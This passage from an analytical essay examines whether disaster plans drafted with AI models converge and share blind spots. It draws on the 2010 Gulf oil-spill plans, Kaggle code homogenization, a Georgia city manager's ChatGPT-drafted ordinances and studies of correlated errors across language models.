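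Kim and Marcouiller cite earlier studies, including one of the damage from the Northridge earthquake in California, that concluded that careful attention to hazards in local planning can reduce risk. Those studies examined comprehensive plans. A mitigation plan has fewer ways to prevent damage if it isn't connected to decisions about building, and most of the plans in Frazier and colleagues' study were not.

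In the earlier example of the fifty counties, the shared draft looked attractive because it failed less often, but nobody has shown that plans with higher scores fail less often. If a shared model raised plan scores across a state, it would therefore be hard to say how much safer the state had become, so the benefit of sharing a model is uncertain, as is the harm.

### Five oil companies and one drafter

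The clearest case of one drafter writing many plans comes from the oil industry. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven workers and started an oil leak from the seabed. Eight weeks later, with the well still leaking, the heads of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, Shell and BP America testified before a subcommittee of the House of Representatives. The hearing transcript, *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2010), includes a detailed comparison of the five companies' spill response plans for the Gulf.

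Each of the five plans ran to more than 500 pages. Edward Markey, who chaired the subcommittee, said that their content was 90% identical. Henry Waxman, who chaired the full committee, said that the same firm, The Response Group, had written all five.

Some of the shared text was absurd. Four of the plans discussed protecting walruses, which according to Markey had not lived in the Gulf for three million years. ExxonMobil's and Chevron's plans both discussed the walruses on page 11-6. Three plans listed a phone number for the same University of Miami expert, who had died in 2005, four years before the plan was filed.

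These errors are evidence of copying because local conditions can't explain them, but they did little harm in themselves. Rex Tillerson, ExxonMobil's chief executive, called the mention of walruses and the listing of a dead expert an embarrassment, though he defended the listing, saying the university's research group still existed and its phone numbers still worked.

Tillerson also said that the references to walruses came from broad studies of marine mammals, many of them part of environmental statements by the Minerals Management Service, the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling. Chevron's chief executive, John Watson, said his company had put its plan together in response to the agency's guidelines. So the references may have entered the plans through the regulator's own documents, and The Response Group then spread them.

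The drafter's five plans were 90% identical but shared only some of their obvious mistakes. The walruses appeared in four plans and the dead expert in three, so someone must have changed or left out these passages in the others. All five plans had the more serious weaknesses.

### What mattered more than the walruses

The first serious weakness was that none of the plans adequately addressed the disaster that happened. Under BP's plan, the company would respond to a spill it could not control at its source by activating its response plan and assembling a team of technical experts. ExxonMobil's plan had the same sentence with its own name in it, and the Chevron and ConocoPhillips plans matched too. Shell did not give the committee a plan for controlling a blown-out well. Waxman said Shell would have used the same methods that had already failed at BP's well.

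The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, adds that BP's plan did not cover what to do if the blowout preventer failed or oil reached the coast. A blowout preventer is a set of heavy valves on top of a well, meant to seal it in an emergency. Joe Barton, the committee's senior Republican, said everyone in the industry had come to believe that the preventer would always work.

Separate drafting would not have solved this by itself. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) reports that staff of the commission investigating the spill found BP had no tested technique for stopping a deepwater blowout except drilling a relief well, which takes a long time. Five independent planners could not have described a method that didn't exist, but one of them might have admitted that there wasn't one, which would have made the other four plans look suspicious.

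The second weakness was that the plans relied on the same contractors and equipment. All five companies counted on the Marine Spill Response Corporation for equipment. BP, Chevron, Shell and ExxonMobil had the same contractor to organise oil removal. BP's plan relied on 22,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks oil into small droplets, at Kiln, Mississippi, and Waxman said the other companies' plans relied on it too.

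In their plans, the companies claimed they could handle far more oil than was actually spilling. BP claimed 250,000 barrels a day, Chevron and Shell more than 200,000 each, and ExxonMobil more than 150,000. Together that is over 800,000 barrels a day, but the companies were counting on largely the same boats. At the time of the hearing, the highest estimate of the leak was about 40,000 barrels a day, and the contractors could not keep the oil off the shore. Asked how ExxonMobil would cope with a spill four times as large, Tillerson admitted that when such things happen, "we are not well equipped to deal with them".

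Only one well blew out in 2010, so the five plans didn't fail at once, as fifty flood plans might. But that blowout showed that all five were inadequate, because they promised the same response. While BP was using the equipment, the other four companies were drilling with much less available to them. Two weeks after the hearing, Markey, Waxman and Bart Stupak, another committee member, wrote to ask the four companies whether they had any equipment that wasn't already in use on the BP spill, according to the House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming's *Waxman, Markey, Stupak Question Oil Companies on Spill Response Plans* (2010). They also noted that ships and gear from reserves on the west coast and in Alaska had gone to the Gulf. If a second large spill had happened almost anywhere in the country, there might have been little or no equipment left to respond to it.

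Each oil company had written down an arrangement that looked sound in isolation, as had the Florida nursing homes that signed contracts with the same bus company. A researcher scoring the plans with a checklist would probably have rated them well, since they named experts, contractors, sensitive species and a worst case. But they resembled what Lee Clarke called "fantasy documents". ExxonMobil's plan had nine pages on removing oil and a 40-page appendix on dealing with the press, including 13 press releases drafted in advance.

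### The case for sharing

The companies had a reasonable defence. Tillerson said the similarity should not surprise anyone, because the industry shares its boats, booms and skimmers, and the plans "call upon the same resources to respond". He thought there should be one unified plan, since everyone would need to respond with whatever was available no matter whose well had failed. *House panel cites similarities in majors' spill plans* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2010) reports that Representative Parker Griffith suggested at the same hearing that hospital emergency rooms across the country probably have similar plans too.

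Much of this is right, because huge spills are rare and five separate fleets would sit idle for decades at great expense. A shared fleet works well if spills come one at a time and the fleet is big enough for the largest of them. In 2010 the fleet had to handle only one spill at a time, but it was still too small. Sharing boats does not justify each company promising more than the boats could do, although Tillerson pointed out that regulators had prescribed the method for calculating the worst case.

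Companies can share equipment without sharing text. Tillerson's explanation could account for the five plans listing the same contractors and telephone numbers, but not for their shared references to walruses.

The comparison with emergency rooms is weakened by a difference in testing. Hospitals treat heart attacks every day, so their common procedures have survived constant testing and a bad one would show up quickly, whereas the spill plans had never been tested in a deepwater blowout.

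### How the plans got through, and what changed

The federal government approved BP's June 2009 plan. In *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, the watchdog group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility concluded from the plan's errors that no regulator had seriously read it. The group may be right, but a closer reading would have caught only some of the problems. A careful official would have removed the mention of walruses and asked what BP would do if the blowout preventer failed, but could not have learned from BP's plan alone that other companies were relying on the same contractors.

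The committee asked the companies for the plans only the week before the hearing, and in that time its staff found the identical passages and the shared contractors. The staff needed no special expertise, only all five plans in one place and a reason to compare them.

Legal Planet recounts that the regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had at most four or five employees in Houston trying to oversee BP's response to the Deepwater Horizon spill. One of them compared it to standing in a hurricane. The government soon replaced the agency with a new bureau, which investigated the accident jointly with the Coast Guard. Their report blamed BP, the rig's owner Transocean and other contractors. WRI's *Government Report on Deepwater Horizon Spill Fails to Recognize Its Own Responsibility* (2011) objected that the regulator had not addressed its own part in the disaster.

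The companies responded mainly by sharing more. In July 2010 ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced that they would jointly build a billion-dollar system for containing a deepwater blowout. All four would depend on it, and two blowouts at once might overwhelm it. But it did fill a gap in their identical plans, which had offered only a sentence about assembling experts, and none of the companies would easily have paid for it alone.

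## Does a shared model make plans converge?

Plans can converge in their wording, in the topics they cover, or in the decisions they contain, such as when to open a shelter, and AI drafting may affect each differently. Even if the five oil companies had reworded every page of their spill plans, they would still have been counting on the same boats.

### Wording, topics and decisions

Suppose Alder County's flood plan contains this passage: "If the river reaches 20 feet, the county will open the high school as a shelter. The school will store generator fuel for three days." Birch County, downstream, also has a river and a high school. Its passage could differ from Alder's in any one of these ways:

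| What differs | Birch County's passage |
|---|---|
| **Wording** | "Once the gauge reads 20 feet, officials will turn the high school into a shelter and run its generator on a three-day supply." |
| **Topics** | Alder's two sentences, followed by "Two buses with lifts will collect the residents of the nursing home." |
| **Decisions** | "If the river reaches 14 feet, the county will open the high school as a shelter. The school will store generator fuel for ten days." |

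If a flood cuts the power for a week, the reworded plan fails on the same day as Alder's, although the two share few phrases. The plan with different numbers copies Alder's almost word for word, but its shelter still has power on the seventh day. Correlated failure therefore depends mostly on whether plans contain the same decisions. The topics they cover also matter, because a county that never thinks about its nursing home makes no arrangements for it. Shared wording is mainly a clue that two plans have a common source.

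Simple measures of similarity capture wording better than meaning. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) had 22 people read 105 pairs of answers from a language model and mark whether each pair was meaningfully different. The researchers compared several automatic measures with the majority view of the half who judged without guidance. Measures of shared vocabulary had correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 with that view, where 1 would mean ranking the pairs just as the people did. Language models reached 0.90 or more when told which differences matter for each kind of task, such as the method for a maths problem or the plot for a story. The study was small, and a flood plan is much longer than these answers, but anyone who compares plans would probably also have to define what counts as a real difference.

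### Code that looks more alike

Wording is easier to separate from substance in computer code than in prose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) separates the two in programs from Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning contests. Everyone in a contest works on the same task with the same data, and a leaderboard shows each entry's score. Burtch collected 61,565 programs that 28,926 people had published for 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026.

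He began with the random numbers that many of these programs use, for example to decide which data to hold back for testing. The computer generates them from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed produces the same sequence. Programmers generally think the particular value doesn't matter, and many choose 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about 42% of the submissions that set a seed used the number 42. That share had been rising by about 0.3 percentage points a month. It then rose by about 1.2 points a month, reaching 91.9% by May 2026. People already often chose 42 as a joke, and AI assistants seem to have made the habit nearly universal.

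Burtch measured similarity in two ways to find out whether whole programs had also become more alike. The first, TF-IDF, counts the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each program and gives less weight to those that appear in many programs, so two programs that share unusual variable names look similar. The second uses voyage-code-3, a neural network trained for searching code, to turn each program into a list of 1,024 numbers. Programs that do similar jobs get similar lists even if their variable names differ.

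To check that the two measures captured different things, Burtch built artificial programs that combined five methods with five naming styles. TF-IDF placed programs closer together when they shared a naming style, and voyage-code-3 when they shared a method. Before measuring the real submissions, he removed their comments and hid the seed values, so the spread of 42 as a seed could not affect the results.

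He then calculated two statistics for each contest. The first was the average distance between pairs of submissions. The second, called effective rank, is roughly the number of independent ways in which the submissions differ. It equals exp(−Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ), where *p*ₖ is the share of the total variation that lies along direction *k*. If the variation is spread equally over ten directions, the effective rank is 10, and if it all lies along one, the rank is 1. If half the contestants use one method and half use another, the average distance may be large but the effective rank low, because the programs differ in only one way.

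The average distance in wording showed no trend before ChatGPT's release, then fell by 0.0017 a month from about 0.78, a drop of roughly 9% by May 2026. The effective rank for wording also fell, by 0.16 a month relative to its earlier trend, from about 33. Neither statistic changed significantly for approach. The results were much the same among people who had entered contests before ChatGPT existed, so an influx of beginners can't explain them.

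Burtch's conclusion that there is no evidence of convergence in approach is a little too strong. It seems safer to say that approaches converged much less than wording did. The plausible range for the monthly change in average distance runs from −0.0021 to +0.0006, so a modest convergence could have gone undetected. The effective rank is better evidence, because its range rules out a fall similar to the one in wording. But Burtch also trained a classifier to recognise comments written by a language model and used it to estimate how much AI each contest's entrants had used. Where the AI share was ten percentage points higher, the distance between submissions was 0.017 lower for wording and 0.009 lower for approach, and both differences were statistically significant.

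### Specified and delegated choices

Wording converged most in routine parts of the programs, such as variable names and the commands for loading and plotting data. The choice of machine-learning algorithm did not converge. Burtch's explanation is that contestants tell the assistant which algorithm they want but leave details such as the seed and how to load the data to the model, so those details converge on its defaults.

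This is an inference, because Burtch studied the contestants' programs rather than their prompts, but it fits several experiments he cites. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that stories became more alike when their writers took ideas from an AI model. In a randomised trial by Asirvatham and colleagues (2026), ChatGPT polished students' solutions without narrowing the range of their ideas, presumably because the students did the thinking themselves and used ChatGPT for the prose.

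If the explanation is right, even nontrivial choices can converge. Burtch points out that a programmer who wants a bug fixed may not care how, and that people may defer to a model that they think knows better. In both cases they delegate the approach as well as the details. So the Kaggle results reflect which decisions contestants chose to make themselves, and planners may leave more decisions to the model.

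Kaggle also gives people unusually strong reasons to depart from the defaults. A contestant who submits the same solution as everyone else won't win, and the leaderboard quickly shows whether an idea works. Burtch expects approaches to converge more in routine work, where nobody gains from being original. He does not discuss compliance documents, but a hazard mitigation plan seems a good example, since a standard plan qualifies for grants just as an ingenious one does.

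Burtch also found a sign that similarity does harm even in contests. Kaggle scores entries on one part of the test data while a contest is running and on a hidden part at the end. Contests with more similar submissions had larger collective drops between the two scores, possibly because the contestants had all tuned their programs to the same quirks in the first part. This is a correlation across contests, so something else about them could have caused both the similarity and the drops.

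### Which topics a model raises

A planner who asks a model for "the best way to reduce flood damage" lets the model choose the topic. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) studied which topics language models choose when the user doesn't specify one. They asked 29 models to describe, in a sentence, the best or most promising solution to the climate crisis or to adapting to climate change. Each model answered 64 versions of the question 50 times each, which produced 92,800 answers. They used a language model to pick out the key terms, then sorted the terms into 48 topics, partly by hand.

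Eight families of models allowed a comparison between a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a version that its developer had trained further to give helpful answers. The further training consistently narrowed the range of answers, and larger models gave a narrower range still. Renewable energy became far more common in the answers, while political and social approaches and alternative economic systems became rare.

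Peter and colleagues describe renewable energy as almost 50 times more likely to appear, but this figure is an odds ratio. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 10% of its answers, the odds would be one to nine. Multiplying those odds by 45, the ratio for the larger models, gives five to one, or 83% of answers. The topic would then appear about eight times as often, which is still a very large change.

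The narrowing differed between models. Nuclear power became less common in the output of the eight families after the further training, but it appeared much more often in the output of the study's commercial models, such as Claude Haiku and GPT-5-Nano. Counties that used different models might therefore get somewhat different suggestions. Prompting the commercial models to brainstorm first restored some of the missing topics but made others, such as clean transport, less common. ClimateGPT, a model specialised for climate questions, stayed closest to the variety of the base models.

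The pattern also appeared when Peter and colleagues asked about poverty and homelessness. The trained models favoured retraining workers and a universal basic income, and rarely mentioned reforming how landlords operate. The average distance between key terms fell from 0.71 to 0.59.

These results probably overstate the effect on a full plan. A model that can write only one sentence has to leave nearly everything out, whereas a mitigation plan may run to hundreds of pages, and FEMA's checklist requires it to cover many topics. The comparison with base models is also imperfect, because no planner would use one. It might be better to compare the models with what the planner would otherwise have read. Peter and colleagues cite Wright and colleagues (2026), who found that answers from 27 models contained a much narrower set of claims than basic web searches.

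The effect should be strongest where a plan has room for only a few items, such as its top five projects. Peter and colleagues did not test flood planning, but if models are also biased toward technical solutions there, they would suggest levees and culverts more often than buying out houses or restricting building on the floodplain. Few of the Mississippi basin plans mentioned buyouts, so AI drafting could make an existing gap harder to close.

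### Writing in one style

The wording of plans will almost certainly converge, but this is the least worrying kind of convergence. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models mathematically what happens when many people write with the same assistant for a long time. Each writer has a preferred style *r*, the assistant has a style *q*, and λ measures how far the writer conforms to the assistant's style. The writer's style eventually settles at (1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*. If two writers both have a λ of 0.6, the difference between their styles shrinks to 40% of the difference between their preferred styles.

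Plans are public documents, so the ones that AI helps write will become training text for later models. In the mathematical model, retraining the assistant on the writers' work changes the style they share but doesn't make them more and more alike, as long as everyone conforms to the same degree. The differences between them stay at 40%. An assistant that adapts to each writer preserves more variety. If half of its updates came from the individual writer and half from everyone, the differences would settle at about 57%.

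Thejaswi and colleagues also let writers choose how far to conform. Conforming makes a writer's text clearer to readers, but it also makes everyone else's style less distinctive. Writers ignore this effect on others, so they conform more than is best for the group. If nobody values a distinctive style, this problem disappears and conformity is useful standardisation.

Flood plans are close to that case, because hardly anybody reads them for their style. Thejaswi and colleagues left content and reasoning out of their model and tested it only in simulations, so it can't show how quickly real planners would converge. It does suggest that a state official who finds fifty plans written in the same style has no reason to object to the style itself.

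### What one city delegated

Most officials who draft with a chatbot leave no public record of what they asked for. The reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 records requests to over 120 local governments for chatbot sessions that had helped officials write laws. Some refused, and a handful sent screenshots. Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia (population about 20,000), sent his entire ChatGPT history of 1,974 sessions. Hsieh described Spell's sessions in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026).

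In December 2025, Spell had heard talk of a data centre coming to Kingsland, which had no rules for one. He found rules proposed by planners in DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta, pasted them into ChatGPT and asked it to rewrite them as an ordinance for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. The city council passed the resulting ordinance 3–0 in March 2026. Before the vote, one member praised the work without knowing who had done it.

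Spell had specified the source text, the city and the kind of document, but left ChatGPT to work out which of DeKalb's rules would suit a much smaller place. Kingsland's rules, as described in News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026), kept data centres 500 feet from residential zones, or 300 feet in some cases, with a 100-foot buffer beside non-industrial land. The draft that DeKalb County (2025) published in November has the same three distances. Transformer credits ChatGPT with Kingsland's limits on noise and generator testing, but DeKalb's draft has such limits too, so at least some of Kingsland's rules probably came from DeKalb's planners.

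One detail that apparently carried over from DeKalb County's draft did not fit Kingsland. Kingsland's ordinance allowed large data centres only in light and heavy industrial zones, but the city's code has no heavy industrial district, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026), which summarises Hsieh's findings. DeKalb has such a district, and it appears in both the November draft and the county's revision dated 2 December, three weeks before Spell's request. Spell may have used another version, and "heavy industrial" is a common term that ChatGPT could have added unprompted, but DeKalb is the more likely source.

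DeKalb's rules were also unfinished when Kingsland copied them. As of October 2025, one of the county's five community councils had voted to approve them and the other four had asked for more time. DeKalb's planners acknowledged that the rules might not cover every problem and expected to refine them with experience.

The city had also skipped a public hearing. Transformer reported that Georgia law requires one before zoning decisions, though Spell maintains that a hearing may not have been necessary. Eleven days after the vote, a businessman applied to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. By early May, the city had announced that the ordinance needed more work, including on how it fitted Kingsland's zoning. The council later rescinded the ordinance (Downing, 2026, *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*). The mistake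 came to light within two months, with a large project at stake, but a mistake in an evacuation plan could easily go untested for ten years.

Spell delegated more when he used ChatGPT to draft an ordinance on backflow, which is when water from a customer's pipes runs back into the public supply. ChatGPT offered to expand the draft into a full ordinance, add a resolution setting fees and write a guide for staff. Raw Story reports that Spell replied "yes" each time and that the city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later. Kingsland's water superintendent told Hsieh that a $25 annual registration fee should have been a one-off charge, and Downing adds that he did not recognise another of the fees. The model influenced which documents the city produced as well as what went into them.

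Spell also asked ChatGPT for a policy under Title VI, the federal law against discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) says that the request named only the kind of policy and the city. *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (AI Governance Institute, 2026), another summary of Hsieh's article, says that the city changed only the contact details and passed the policy four days later. Spell told Hsieh that humans review every ordinance, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text as written if it meets his needs.

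Kingsland's data centre rules resemble DeKalb's because Spell chose DeKalb's as his source. If fifty cities each pasted in a different county's rules, ChatGPT might well preserve most of the differences. The Title VI policy had no source except the model, so fifty cities that typed the same short request would probably get much the same policy. That may be harmless, because the same federal law applies to all of them. But the right shelter plan would depend much more on the city, and a request for "a shelter plan for the City of Kingsland" would be just as short.

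Kingsland is one city, and Spell was unusually open, so his habits may not be typical. Mila Gascó-Hernández, a University at Albany researcher who studies how local governments use AI, told Transformer that she sees public employees use AI output without "reading it, reviewing it, adapting it to their local context".

### What planners will probably delegate

None of these studies compared disaster plans that different communities drafted with the same model, and DHS reported no such comparison from FEMA's pilot. Burtch's explanation is the best available guide, and it suggests that plans may converge on the choices planners don't bother to specify.

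Planners will probably specify the projects they want the federal government to pay for. Officials argue about these, voters notice them, and a county usually knows it wants a new culvert on a particular road before anyone uses a chatbot. Planners will also specify past floods and the names of vulnerable places, which they can copy from their own records. These parts should still differ from plan to plan.

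Timelines and hazard rankings are more likely to converge. Planners in the Mississippi basin often left them out, but a model can supply both in seconds. When a plan has no timeline, a reviewer can at least see that nobody has decided when the work will happen, whereas "within 18 to 24 months" looks like a decision even if no one in the county made it.

The riskiest delegated choices are probably assumptions that planners don't notice. Someone who asks for a section on shelters may think about the building and the beds but not to specify how long the power will be off, what share of residents will come, or how soon outside help will arrive. The model has to assume something about each of these, and its assumptions will look too ordinary to question, like a random seed of 42 in code.

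The most important decision in a mitigation plan is usually which projects to build, and officials pay attention to that. An emergency operations plan depends much more on thresholds and quantities, such as the river level that triggers an evacuation. AI drafting may therefore increase the risk of correlated failure more for operations plans than for mitigation plans.

Planners often update a mitigation plan by pasting the old one into the model, which should slow convergence. The old plan gives the model thousands of local choices to preserve, much as Spell gave it DeKalb's distances. Convergence should therefore be strongest in places that are writing their first plan, and in sections that are new to everyone. When FEMA adds a requirement, thousands of communities need text on the same subject within a few years, and none has an old version to paste in.

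## Do plans from one model share blind spots?

Convergence does no harm if the plans' shared content is right. If fifty counties all plan to put their shelter generators above flood level because a model suggested it, they are safer. Peter and colleagues similarly point out that training can narrow a model's answers partly by making them more accurate.

A shared blind spot is a mistake or omission that appears in many plans and that their reviewers miss. Suppose a model puts the same wrong assumption into 40 of the 50 counties' drafts, and a reviewer misses that kind of mistake one time in ten. If 40 reviewers work independently, four plans on average keep the mistake, and the chance that more than ten do (enough to overwhelm the counties in the earlier example) is about 0.15%. If all 40 counties use one AI reviewer that gives the same verdict every time, the chance that all 40 plans keep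 the mistake is 10%.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Most of the evidence on shared mistakes comes from exam questions, which have known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used results from hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it took the questions both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

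On Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford University, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. Two models that were both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% by chance.

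Part of this excess is probably due to some wrong options being more tempting than others, which would lead even unrelated models to pick the same wrong answer more often than random guessers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Jo and colleagues adjusted similar data for difficulty, and the same adjustment would presumably shrink the excess here.

Models agreed on errors more often when they came from the same company or were both more accurate. On Helm, sharing a company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points. Agreement rose by about 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, even after controlling for company. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the effects were about 7 points for company and 5 for accuracy. Planners have good reason to choose the most accurate models they can afford, but the best models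 from competing companies tend to share more errors than weaker ones do.

Some pairs of models gave nearly identical wrong answers. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. If one county had bought the Google model and another the Writer model, they would have believed they were using different tools.

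The 60% figure covers only questions that both models get wrong, so it overstates the chance that a second model repeats a given mistake. Suppose Alder County's model gets 20 facts wrong out of 100, and Birch County's model, from another company, gets ten of the same 20 wrong. If the models give the same wrong answer on 60% of those ten, the two plans share six mistakes, and Birch's plan doesn't repeat Alder's other 14. Buying from different vendors therefore gives the counties some independence, though less than it seems. Two counties using the same version of one model would presumably share far more mistakes.

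Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were surely unsuitable for the job, so not all of these rejections were errors. But firms that choose their models separately can still reject many of the same people, and plans could likewise all leave out residents without cars.

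### Why models from different companies agree

One explanation is that the companies build their models from the same materials. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested this before chatbots became widespread. It measured how often every system in a group failed the same person, divided by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. On three datasets used in fairness research, training the systems on the same data reliably made their failures more alike.

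In one study, sharing a base model had mixed effects on whether systems failed in the same way, which surprised the researchers. They adapted one general image model and one general text model to several tasks each. Failures were more alike when they trained only a small final layer than when they retrained the whole model. These models were much smaller than today's chatbots, but the result suggests that two planning products built on one model could differ if their vendors had retrained it heavily. A vendor that only adds instructions and a few documents would probably change much less. Shared training data is harder to avoid, because developers all draw on the public web, which contains the same published disaster plans.

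The instructions can also cause shared mistakes. Ron and colleagues had AI agents write 48 versions of the anti-missile program and traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The same few bugs recurred across different companies' agents and different programming languages. FEMA's planning guide is a similar specification for mitigation plans, so if a requirement is vague, several models may misread it in the same way. Changing the model would not help much with those mistakes, and human planners could make them too.

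### Newer models and larger groups

The models in Kim and colleagues' data are now old. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and automatic marking against an answer key could have rejected a few correct answers.

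Chen also proved that correlations between pairs can't determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter. All three could still be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. The fifty counties need to know how often many plans fail together, so even good data on pairs of models would not be enough.

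Question format matters too. When Chen gave models graduate-level science questions without the multiple-choice options, the share that every model got wrong rose to 12.7%. Multiple-choice tests can hide questions that no model can answer, because when dozens of models choose among four options, at least one will nearly always be right by luck. Planners' requests, such as for a shelter section, also come without options.

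Chen counted a question as a joint failure even when the models gave different wrong answers. This is arguably the better measure for disasters, because fifty plans that are each wrong about the shelter in a different way would all still fail in the flood, though their mistakes would be harder to trace to one source.

### Local facts

A wrong exam answer is still quite different from a mistake in a county's plan, because exams mostly test general knowledge and a plan depends on local facts. The planner can also supply those facts, in which case gaps in the model's knowledge of them hardly matter.

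*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes closer to the planner's situation, because the answers are specific to one country. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. This is a serious problem for pooling several models' answers, because when the majority was wrong, at least one model was usually right.

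Many of the choices that planners leave to a model are estimates, such as how long the power will be off. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in typical crowds of human forecasters. The gap is probably smaller for planners who copy from each other and follow one guide, because their errors are likely more correlated than those of such crowds. Even so, three vendors' estimates of the same quantity would give a county little more information than one.

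The closest evidence from disasters concerns satellite images. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, showed 27 models images from 43 disasters, some taken before the event and some after. They asked whether the buildings were damaged, and in some versions added a sentence that named a place without mentioning any disaster. The results, averaged over the models, were:

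| Place named in the request | Reported damage where there was none | Reported damage where it was real |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| **The true site of the disaster** | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| **A place not known for disasters** | 2.5% | 54.5% |

Naming the true site in the request led 24 of the 27 models to raise more false alarms, and naming a place not known for disasters led 26 of them to miss more real damage. The models came from many developers but erred in the same direction, apparently because of what they had learned about famous disasters. The effect was larger for disasters the models knew more about, and it carried over to simulated decisions about where to send a rescue team.

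Planners nearly always name their county when they ask for a draft. If the same bias affects drafting, a county famous for one hurricane might get a plan that focuses too much on hurricanes, and counties that have never been in the news might get plans that understate their risks. Most counties are in the second group, so their plans would all err in the same direction. But nobody has shown this for plans, and pasting in the county's own flood records would probably reduce the bias.

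### What models leave out

An omitted hazard is harder to study than a wrong answer because researchers need to know what the plan should have included. Research on AI in disaster management offers little help. For example, *Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management* (2025) describes mitigation tools including one that sorts social media posts about failing infrastructure and one that answers questions about vulnerable communities, but neither task is much like writing a plan.

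*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of shared omissions, using academic citations. The researchers collected 120 real papers on one machine-learning technique. They repeatedly gave a model 30 of the papers, chosen at random, and asked it to write a short review or position piece citing at most ten. They kept the titles and abstracts but replaced the authors' names and dates so that the model couldn't favour famous researchers.

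Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic favoured very similar papers when choosing what to cite. The most-cited tenth of the papers received 23% to 30% of each model's citations, compared with about 16% if the model had chosen at random. Each model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, though each paper came up about 30 times. The models' preferences correlated at about 0.7 between companies and about 0.8 within them. Even the best mixture of models had more than half of the average model's excess concentration over random choice.

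Alemohammad and colleagues gave eight experts 53 of the same tasks and found no detectable shared preference. One expert did 41 of the tasks, so this isn't strong evidence about experts in general. There is also no correct list of papers to cite, so the study shows that the reviews neglect the same papers, not that they share an error. This is still worrying because every reference can be real and every review can look reasonable. Only someone who compares many reviews would notice that the same papers are missing.

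Without the limit of ten citations, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices looked random. If planning works similarly, the list of hazards in a mitigation plan should be fairly safe from shared blind spots, since it has no length limit and FEMA requires planners to explain what they leave out. A county's short list of top-ranked projects is more exposed, as the results of Peter and colleagues also suggest.

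A document can also cover every topic and lack the facts. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 121 human-written and 261 AI-written situation reports, the bulletins that relief agencies issue during a disaster. It listed 15 kinds of information that such a report should contain. For Cyclone Idai, the best group of AI reports scored 0.827 for completeness against a human benchmark of 0.821, a negligible difference. But across the three main disasters studied, the AI reports reproduced only 5.4% to 11.0% of the official figures published the same day. A county's AI draft could likewise earn a high plan-quality score while lacking the facts, although planners have more time than relief workers to add the right numbers.

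Readers seem to notice omissions less easily than invented facts. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), on mental health advice, found that omissions were more common than hallucinations and harder for users to recognise. People in distress are a special case, but the reason probably applies more widely. Readers can see an invented fact and question it, but they can only spot an omission if they already know what should be there.

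### When one model checks another

An office without a second planner might ask another model to review its draft. Kim and colleagues tested a version of this by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each marker overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected their correct answers when its own were wrong. A model reviewing a plan might similarly object to an accurate local detail because it is unusual.

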